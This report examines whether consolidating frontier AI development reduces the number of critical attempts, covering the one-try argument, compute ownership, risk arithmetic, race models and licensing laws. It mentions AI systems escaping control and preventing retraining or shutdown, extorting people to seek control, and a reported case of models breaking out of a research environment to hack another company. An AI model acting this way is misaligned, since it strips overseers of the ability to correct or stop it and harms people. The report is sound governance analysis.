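# Consolidating frontier AI development to reduce the number of critical attempts

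## What it means to consolidate frontier AI development

Consolidation of frontier AI development is any reduction in the number of organisations that independently decide to make critical attempts, whether through law, agreement or the market. A critical attempt is building or deploying an AI system so capable that nobody could correct a failure of its alignment or control. Alignment means the system pursues the aims its developers intended, and control means people can contain or stop it even if it does not. A frontier developer is an organisation able to train models at or near the highest capability of its time, and so one of the few that could come to make a critical attempt.

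People who favour consolidation argue that each critical attempt carries some risk of irreversible catastrophe, so there should be fewer developers making fewer attempts. Opponents mostly worry about who would hold power after consolidation and about the developers that no regime would reach.

### Why there may be no second try

The claim that humanity gets one try at superhuman AI comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

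Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) sets out the one-try argument at length, mostly through old failures in engineering and war. In 1982 NASA sent its Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update meant to spare an ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. Since every update arrived through that antenna, NASA could not send a repair and lost the lander permanently. The error had disabled the engineers' means of correcting errors. Developers can also correct errors in an AI system by retraining it or switching it off, but a system that had escaped their control could prevent both.

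On this view, testing beforehand is of limited help because every safe test uses a system too weak to do lasting harm. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion, when the borrower can tell which sum is worth stealing. He does not claim that every mistake would be fatal, only that some could not be undone. France in 1940 could lose a skirmish and fight on, but it could not go back to 1929 and build its fortifications elsewhere.

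Critics tend to accept part of this. One reader replied to the essay with quotations from several of them, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Another reader took their common view to be that there is a first critical try, but that developers can learn a good deal from experiments before it and use earlier AI systems for safety work. The dispute is then over how much of what people learn from weaker systems still holds for stronger ones, and this reader objected that the essay contains nothing to establish how much. The objection seems fair, because a lost space probe is evidence that lessons can fail to carry over, but not of how often they will fail to in AI. The same reader also pointed out that if developers hand much of the safety work to AI systems, several different moments could count as the first critical try. That would make attempts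 harder to ration, since a regulator would have to recognise one in advance.

### What a frontier model takes

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power. Skilled people have to supply and combine all three. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, and a handful of firms dominate several steps in making them, including design, the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the circuits, and fabrication. Sastry and colleagues therefore see chips as the input governments can most easily regulate.

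Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest training run of known size as of mid-2026 was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so developers have probably used much more for later models without publishing the figures.

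Runs of this size need buildings full of specialised chips. Analysts measure their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, had a capacity of roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and had cost $35 billion. Few organisations can afford this. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

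Staff are the other large cost. Epoch AI estimated that research staff made up 29–49% of the development cost of models from the generation of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and hardware 47–67%. The staff share may well be lower now because spending on compute has risen steeply since then, though competition for researchers tends to raise it.

Ownership of the chips is even more concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies like these.

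Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A competitor that learns from the leader which ideas work can skip much of that spending and reach a similar result later for a fraction of the price. This makes it harder to limit frontier development to a few developers.

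### The frontier developers in December 2026

The three leading developers of frontier AI are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (through Google DeepMind). In October, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's yearly survey, called the frontier "a three-lab race". By late November, the commentator Michael Parekh was writing of two labs. His *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) puts the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI level at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one score.

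Two more American developers, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (the former xAI), have the computing capacity to stay close. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
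| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The figures cover all uses of a developer's chips, including serving customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. They are also a year old. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, and SpaceX has since begun renting out part of its capacity to Anthropic, Google and others.

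Epoch AI counts DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba among China's most notable AI developers. It found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Chinese developers are more constrained by money than their American rivals. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

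The number of frontier developers thus depends on what counts as "near" the highest capability. A strict definition gives three, while one that includes developers about half a year behind gives eleven. A regime designed for the three would not cover most of the eleven.

Open-weight models complicate the count further. Anyone may download, run and modify their trained parameters, and Chinese developers make many of the best. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag looks somewhat longer in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government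 institute's estimate of four to seven. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards. If a developer published the weights of a system capable enough for a critical attempt, the number of organisations able to deploy it would depend little on how many could train it.

### Organisations, attempts and decisions

People debating consolidation often conflate the number of organisations at the frontier, the number of attempts they make, and the number of independent decisions behind those attempts. To see the difference, suppose five developers each plan two critical attempts, ten in all.

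If the five companies merge and the new company keeps every plan, it will still make ten attempts. But if an early attempt goes wrong in a survivable way, a single board can cancel the rest, though it might not choose to. Before the merger, a company's board would have had to persuade four rivals to cancel theirs.

Suppose instead that the five organisations stay separate and each gives up one of its two attempts. This halves the number of attempts, but each organisation still decides for itself when to go ahead, and none can stop another.

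In a third arrangement, all five developers stay in business and still choose what to propose, but they are subject to a stopping rule, which is a shared rule or authority that can halt further attempts by everyone it covers. This is also consolidation, even though the number of companies doesn't change.

Consolidation is defined by how many parties independently decide whether to go ahead with a critical attempt, because each one adds a separate chance that somebody will. Sharing suppliers therefore does not by itself consolidate developers. Several frontier developers rent chips from the same cloud companies, but they still decide separately unless a cloud company is able and willing to refuse them chips for a particular run.

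### The routes

Governments and companies could reduce the number of deciders in several ways, and some of these need no plan at all.

- **Licence.** Under a licensing regime, nobody may train or release a covered model without prior official permission.
- **Threshold.** A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply, and lawmakers can use it to settle which developers a licence or a ban covers.
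- **Single project.** A government could allow only one organisation in its country to train frontier models, which would make that organisation a centralised project.
- **Joint project.** Several states could pool their chips and researchers in one undertaking; Sastry and colleagues include a "joint AI megaproject" among the uses to which policymakers could put compute.
- **Common limits.** Developers could remain separate and accept the same ceiling on what they build, with inspectors or the hardware itself to enforce it.
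- **Market exit.** A developer can run out of money, sell itself, give up on the frontier or lose its key staff through an acqui-hire, a deal in which a larger company hires a start-up's leading people and often licenses its technology without buying the firm.

These routes combine easily. For instance, a licence usually needs a threshold, and a joint project would achieve little if its members kept running rival projects at home.

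### From atomic energy to OpenAI's charter

The idea that a dangerous technology should have few developers, or only one, is older than the AI industry. After the Second World War, American officials and scientists proposed putting the riskiest parts of atomic energy under an international authority. The United States presented this proposal to the United Nations in 1946 as the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Writers on AI still make the comparison, and Sastry and colleagues discuss the analogy between compute and uranium in an appendix.

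In 2018 OpenAI, a leading developer, wrote a version of this idea into its charter. The company warned that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on each case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

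This promise was consolidation by voluntary exit, timed for the moment when an attempt might become critical. It bound only OpenAI, which would judge for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough to deserve help. OpenAI also committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it held that advocacy for policy and safety would not be enough. A company that keeps that commitment will seldom be clearly behind, and when two developers are level at the top, as in November 2026, each can regard itself as the careful one.

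OpenAI never invoked the clause. The company published new principles in April 2026 that omit the promise (Euronews, 2026), though the old charter was still on its website in June. Earlier in April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared AGI to a "ring of power" that drives people to do crazy things. He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that no one would have the ring.

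## How the number of developers affects the chance of catastrophe

OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing because a race late in AI development might leave no time for precautions. Supporters of consolidation also argue that if each critical attempt carries some risk, more attempts mean more total risk, even if nobody hurries.

### Drawing from an urn

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar considered whether the West should merge its AGI projects. They were very unsure, but guessed that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that Davidson and Hadshar had missed an important reason for having fewer projects.

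The reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds good and bad AIs. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the same analogy for dangerous inventions in general.) Alignment research raises the share of good balls, but every project draws at least once, and a single bad ball could cause a catastrophe. People should therefore raise that share as much as they can and draw as rarely as they can.

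This follows only if a bad draw does more harm than a good draw can prevent. The reader thought it does, arguing that if two groups with similar resources set out to destroy humanity and to protect it, the destroyers would win. People are easy to kill and, unlike software, cannot be restored. An AI seeking control might need to extort only a few of them. Engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons also seem to favour the attacker. An aligned system that arrived three months before a misaligned one would then provide little protection. The reader granted that killing everyone with present technology would be hard and that some defences would work, such as controlling who may use advanced chips, but pointed out that most of those defences are forms of central control.

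The reader offered all this as intuition, and some of the support is weak. For example, the reader noted that assassins have killed 8% of American presidents. That shows attackers can reach one well-guarded person, but it is little evidence that they could defeat a whole civilisation defended by powerful AI systems.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose n developers each make k critical attempts, and each attempt has the same probability p of ending in irreversible catastrophe, independently of the rest. Humanity comes through only if all nk attempts go well, which has probability (1 − p)^(nk). The chance of catastrophe is therefore:

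1 − (1 − p)^(nk)

If each attempt carried a 10% risk of catastrophe (p = 10%), five developers making one attempt each would bring the total risk to 41%, and five making two each would bring it to 65%. The 10% figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured p.

The formula contains n and k only as a product, so a single project that makes five attempts in a row also has a 41% risk of catastrophe. Merging five developers therefore helps only if it brings a stopping rule that lets one authority end the attempts once one has produced a system it trusts.

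A single authority could also space attempts out and learn from each. The reader on LessWrong wanted developers to inspect each system carefully and use any aligned one for alignment research before anyone made another attempt. If each successful attempt halved the risk of the next, five in a row would carry a combined risk of 18%. Five developers making their attempts at the same time would not get this reduction in risk.

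Consolidation may also change p, the risk per attempt. A merged project might be more careful because it has fewer rivals, or more dangerous because pooling the developers' chips lets it move faster. If it makes fewer attempts, each can be riskier than those of the developers it replaces without raising the total risk. At p = 10%, a merged project that makes one attempt is safer than five separate attempts as long as its risk is below 41%. If it makes two attempts, the risk of each must be below 23%, and if it makes three, below 16%. With five attempts, the limit is 10%, the same as p. In general, m attempts at risk q are safer than N attempts at risk p if q is below 1 − (1 − p)^(N/m).

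| Risk of each separate attempt | Total for five attempts (break-even for one) | Total for four attempts | Break-even for each of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 23% |
| 30% | 83% | 76% | 59% |
| 50% | 97% | 94% | 82% |

A centralised project could be four times as dangerous per attempt as the companies it replaced and still make catastrophe slightly less likely overall, provided that it stopped after one attempt. The calculation also assumes that no developers, hidden or otherwise, remain outside the regime.

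The table also shows that a single withdrawal achieves little when attempts are very risky. Going from five attempts to four removes about a fifth of the total risk at p = 2%, but only lowers the total from 97% to 94% at p = 50%. *Marginal Risk is BS*, an essay against judging developers by how much they add to the existing danger, gives a naive estimate that one developer accounts for a third to a tenth of the total, because there are three to ten at the frontier. This estimate is roughly right when p is small. When p is large, each developer can truthfully say that its own exit would hardly help, even though together they make disaster nearly certain.

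### When the count stops mattering

The formula applies only if attempts fail independently. Suppose all five developers train their systems by the same method, and that method has a 10% chance of having a hidden flaw. Then either every system fails or none does, so the risk is 10% whether there is one attempt or five. If failures are partly correlated, the risk from five attempts is between 10% and 41%.

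*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives a historical example of this kind. Some Manhattan Project physicists feared that an atomic explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. They were unsure which model of the physics was right, and under any given model the probability of such a reaction was either zero or one. If the first test was safe, a hundred repeats would also have been safe.

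The number of developers also stops mattering if the first sufficiently powerful system determines the outcome. A misaligned system would end everyone's chances, and an aligned one would stop any dangerous successor. A reader of *Marginal Risk is BS* worked through an example with three developers, each 80% likely to build a system that could kill everyone, and each with only a 10% chance of having aligned it by then. The chance that at least one of them builds such a system is 99.2%, and the chance of catastrophe is 89.3%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 86.4% with two developers and 72% with one. The number still has some effect in this example, but only because having more developers makes it likelier that anyone builds such a system at all.

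Someone who expects an aligned first system to hold off all later ones rejects the premise that attack beats defence, and the urn argument is weaker without that premise.

### Could one careful developer save the rest?

Davidson replied to the urn analogy that a single responsible developer might make the others safer too, in any of three ways. It could find a solution to alignment that works for stronger systems and share it. It could produce convincing experimental evidence that standard training leads AI systems to seek power against their developers' wishes. Or it could show that safe development is commercially viable, which would leave its rivals without an excuse. He thought that picking one of the top five companies at random and closing the others would make convincing evidence of power-seeking meaningfully less likely.

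He also said he would rather have five projects of which two had solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. This view and the urn imply very different risks. Suppose five projects each have an independent 40% chance of success. If one failure is enough for catastrophe, the risk is 99%. If one success is enough to prevent it, the risk is 8%, because all five would have to fail. A single project has a risk of 60% either way. Whether four more projects raise or lower the risk depends almost entirely on how well an aligned system can counter a misaligned one, and no experiment has tested that at the relevant level of capability.

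The reader was not persuaded that one company's success would spread to others. Sharing an alignment solution would give competitors valuable intellectual property, and the reader had seen companies share little safety research directly useful in products over the previous year. Evidence of danger would help only if somebody acted on it. If governments responded by stopping the other companies, the reader would call that centralisation, but Davidson used the word only for a single project doing all the pre-training, and preferred regulating several projects. The disagreement is partly about words, since a government able to halt every company provides a stopping rule whichever term is used. The reader put the chance of meaningfully changing the risk at 75% for a shared solution, but only 30% for convincing evidence of danger and 20% for good practice.

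Company policies give some support to the pessimistic side. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some frontier companies have safety frameworks that let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. Under such rules, one careless developer can lead others to weaken theirs.

Davidson expected the good apple to win by a large margin at the capabilities of 2024 and for a few years after, but he thought this could easily reverse once AI was superhuman and able to design weapons that could end the world. Critical attempts mostly fall in that later period, because by definition their failures can't be corrected. So one could consistently want several developers during the experimental years and very few afterwards. But somebody would have to recognise the change in time, and the developers would have to give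 up their independence just when it was most valuable to them.

### How racing raises the risk of each attempt

So far p has stayed fixed as the number of developers changed, but developers who compete may also take more risk in each attempt. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this, in which n teams race to build the first AI and only the winner's AI matters. Each team has an ability between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

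When no team knows any team's ability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ is at least en. If µ and e both equal 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity (e) is halved, two teams take full precautions, while the risk with five is still 60%.

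There is one exception: extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five.

An experiment with human players also linked unsafe development to falling behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of private risk. The result matters for the number of developers because a large field will usually include somebody who is behind.

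*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect for an industry closer to today's. Its model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable. Labs that reach the end early have a better chance at a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys all the labs. Going slower gives safety research more time to accumulate.

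| Arrangement | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule on speed | 69 | 6% |

Gan set up the main version so that total danger at a given speed is the same for any number of labs. The rise from 53% to 81% therefore owes nothing to extra draws from the urn and comes entirely from labs going faster. (Four and five labs give the same result because both have hit the model's ceiling on research.)

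A lab will accept a month's delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by enough. With N labs, Gan calculates the required fall as Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The requirement is 0.05 per month for two labs, 0.083 for three and 0.106 for four. Of the 0.083, only 0.0025 comes from ordinary impatience (r), while 0.005 comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates and 0.075 from the contest for the prize. A common rule removes everything except the impatience, which is why three labs under such a rule are so much safer than two labs racing. If one of the three slows to the same pace alone, the risk falls only from 75% to 57%, because its rivals keep most of their speed.

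The figures deserve little trust, because Gan took the 75% for three racing labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule still lowers it, to about 4%. But if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, labs in the model would not race as hard as Gan assumes, however strong the contest between them.

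*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. The industry has a fixed pool of resources, and splitting it among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because each would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, reports that in the same model, giving each firm more resources can make the outcome safer when there are few competitors, since each can then pursue both safety and speed.

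Polborn's earlier model is less favorable to consolidation. All developers in it face the same unknown danger threshold, and the least restrained one determines whether anyone crosses it, so adding developers does not add separate chances of catastrophe. A lone developer would be the most careful, and two rivals would be the most reckless. Each additional rival beyond two reduces the temptation to loosen restraints, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more competitors. If the model is right, merging five developers into two could be worse than keeping them separate.

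The result depends on how much the developers want to win. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that two is the worst number only if the most reckless developer values victory less than it dreads catastrophe. If it values victory three times as much as it dreads catastrophe, the worst number is three. The condition also describes only the more restrained outcomes, since everyone abandoning restraint is always an equilibrium in this model. The models also differ on how much stopping at two rivals helps. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with halved enmity, two teams are as safe as one. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two reduces risk only about a third as much as a common rule would.

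Shared technology may increase the risk by encouraging developers to rush, even though it removes the effect of the number of developers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms deciding whether to release an AI early or test it first. The firms are more likely to rush when their technologies are more alike, because being first is most valuable when the rival's product is also safe, and similar products tend to be safe together. However, the firms can withdraw a product that proves unsafe, so the model fits ordinary releases better than critical attempts.

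Rivals may also restrain themselves without merging. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger begins when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is harder when a firm can hide its progress until release, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

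Armstrong and colleagues had found the opposite, that the risk was lowest when teams knew nothing of each other's abilities. The results probably differ because of timing. Armstrong's teams choose a level of safety once, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages them to cut it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves, so it is useful to see them. Frontier developers do watch and respond to each other, which makes Fudenberg and Koh's newer model more realistic on this point. But that model gives both firms the same view of the danger, and real developers disagree about it.

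### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement raises the chance of a bad attempt even when nobody is racing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. Each person honestly estimates whether the action would do good, but the estimates contain errors, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the 1850s. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, released some in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

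If each person has an independent chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good one, so the chance that at least one of four people acts is about 50%.

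This formula looks like the urn formula, but p means something different. In the curse, p is the chance that a developer misjudges a single plan that would be equally bad whoever carried it out. In the urn, p is the chance that a particular attempt goes wrong, even if everyone has judged the odds correctly. If five developers agree that each attempt carries a 10% risk and all go ahead, the total risk is still 41%. Discussion might correct their errors of judgement, but it lowers the risk from repeated attempts only if it leads them to make fewer.

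Bostrom and colleagues also describe a solution that requires no discussion. Each person should ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it unwise, and act only if it still looks good. In their example, the estimated value each person should require before acting is 0.54 with two people and 1 with four. An AI developer would have to apply this caution against its own commercial interest, whereas the people in the model have no such interest.

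The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action, as the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group does too little. A stopping rule that any one developer could trigger would have the same problem. For critical attempts, too much caution may be the better error, because developers can usually make a postponed attempt later.

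## Licences to develop frontier AI

A government that required a licence could halt critical attempts while leaving developers as separate companies. American developers do not currently need a licence. Politicians, researchers and one leading developer have proposed regimes ranging from full licensing to much weaker requirements.

### The proposals of 2023

In April 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told the US Senate that the country needed a licensing regime for AI. Altman endorsed licensing requirements before the Senate the following month. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which developers would need a licence. To get one, they would have to manage risks, test models before release, govern their data and report incidents. Officials could audit them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for an American licensing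 agency, cites all three as signs of support.

The main academic case, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), came out that July. Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring one licence to develop a frontier model and another to release it widely. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest AI, where other rules seemed inadequate, and that requiring them for the models of 2023 might be excessive.

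They thought a licence to release might not be enough, for three reasons. Somebody could steal a model before its release. Developers also use models internally and test them on hired workers before releasing them, so it is hard to say when deployment begins. And a developer may never release a model, but instead use it to produce inventions to sell.

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, replied that a model is only a mathematical function and harms nobody until someone uses it, so governments should regulate risky uses rather than development. But developers have to run a model to train and test it. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. A licence that applied only to release would not have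 covered those tests, and it could also miss a critical attempt that occurred during training or testing.

### From application to recall

*Certified Safe* adapts the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) process for certifying new aircraft. A new agency would supervise any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10^26 FLOP, and would have to approve each stage before the next could begin.

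1. The developer tells the agency how much compute it plans to use. Most projects fall below the threshold and need nothing further, though the agency can call in an unusual design that falls slightly short.
2. The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model's architecture and data, the training timetable, and its safety and security measures. It also predicts what the model will be able to do at several checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. A board of officials and outside experts decides.
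3. During training, the developer tests the checkpoints against its predictions. Meanwhile it and the agency agree on a list of requirements for release and on experiments to show that the model meets each one.
4. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency verifies the results. If the model passes, the agency permits release under stated conditions.
5. The agency keeps watching the model and can order a recall, much as the FAA grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX airliners in January 2024 until airlines had inspected them.

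The developer has a reason to predict the model's capabilities honestly. If it overstates them, it has to pay for safeguards it doesn't need, and if it understates them, the agency may pause the run.

Much of a licensing scheme depends on tests that nobody has yet designed. According to *Certified Safe*, two of the main obstacles are writing a complete list of requirements and finding experiments that reliably show a model meets them. A developer could also report false results or secretly use an unapproved model inside the company.

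Drug regulators had decades to solve similar problems, and they learned from disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze killed more than 100 Americans. Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject a drug. It made proper clinical trials compulsory in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. An AI agency could learn from ordinary accidents in the same way, but not from a failed critical attempt.

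### The disclosure laws already in force

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it called this threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims, and Illinois passed a transparency law in 2026. A developer that makes the required disclosures can go ahead with a dangerous model, because none of these laws requires it to wait for approval.

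The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act's timetable let the European Commission start enforcing this requirement in August 2026, with fines and, if necessary, orders to withdraw a model. But developers don't need the Commission's permission to train or release these models.

Stricter American bills have mostly stalled. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the states had passed only modest measures that mirrored existing industry practice. Congress may override even these, as President Trump has urged. Anthropic asked Congress not to do so without a rigorous federal law, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*.

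Hawley's later bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), falls between a disclosure requirement and a licence. Developers would have to join a federal testing programme before releasing an advanced system, but wouldn't have to pass the tests. Those that didn't take part would be liable to fines of at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary would later recommend permanent rules, which could include licensing.

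### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation in June 2026. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* explained that the company had previously asked only for transparency because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and early rules might have missed the worst of them. He now considered the risks clear, citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He wanted the government to treat frontier models like aircraft, requiring outside testing and having the power to block or reverse a release. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

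Anthropic (2026) published the details as a framework for legislators. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a report on these risks at least every six months, including risks from any substantially riskier models used only inside the company. An independent evaluator would have access to the unredacted report and the best models, and would publish a review of the report.

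Under the framework, an agency could fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it had corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. It could take these steps only for listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or evaluator. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the danger, and legislators could also require it to go through the courts.

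Despite the comparison with aircraft, this is not a licensing regime, because a developer needs no permission to train a model and may release one unless the agency has found a violation. OpenAI's own proposal, published eight days earlier, is weaker still because its evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

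In August David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, called Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for their queues. Kahn reports that Sacks predicted models would wait in long queues for approval and the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints. Sacks also argued that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize".

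The worry about queues is reasonable for a full licence. The FDA takes six to ten months to decide on a new drug, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a review that slow could use up most or all of the lead in released products. The worry applies less to Anthropic's framework, under which developers would not normally have to wait. But the agency might then act only after a release, which would be too late for a critical attempt, and no agency can recall open weights. Amodei accepts that AI may soon be more like nuclear material than aircraft, and that governments may then need stronger measures.

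### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September 2026 that would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

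The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Officials would also have to approve each advanced system before it is deployed (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

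A separate clause bans any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and the first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors themselves described current models as able to automate research. Read literally, the clause would therefore outlaw models that the leading developers already use, even if they kept them in-house, and would leave the department little to license.

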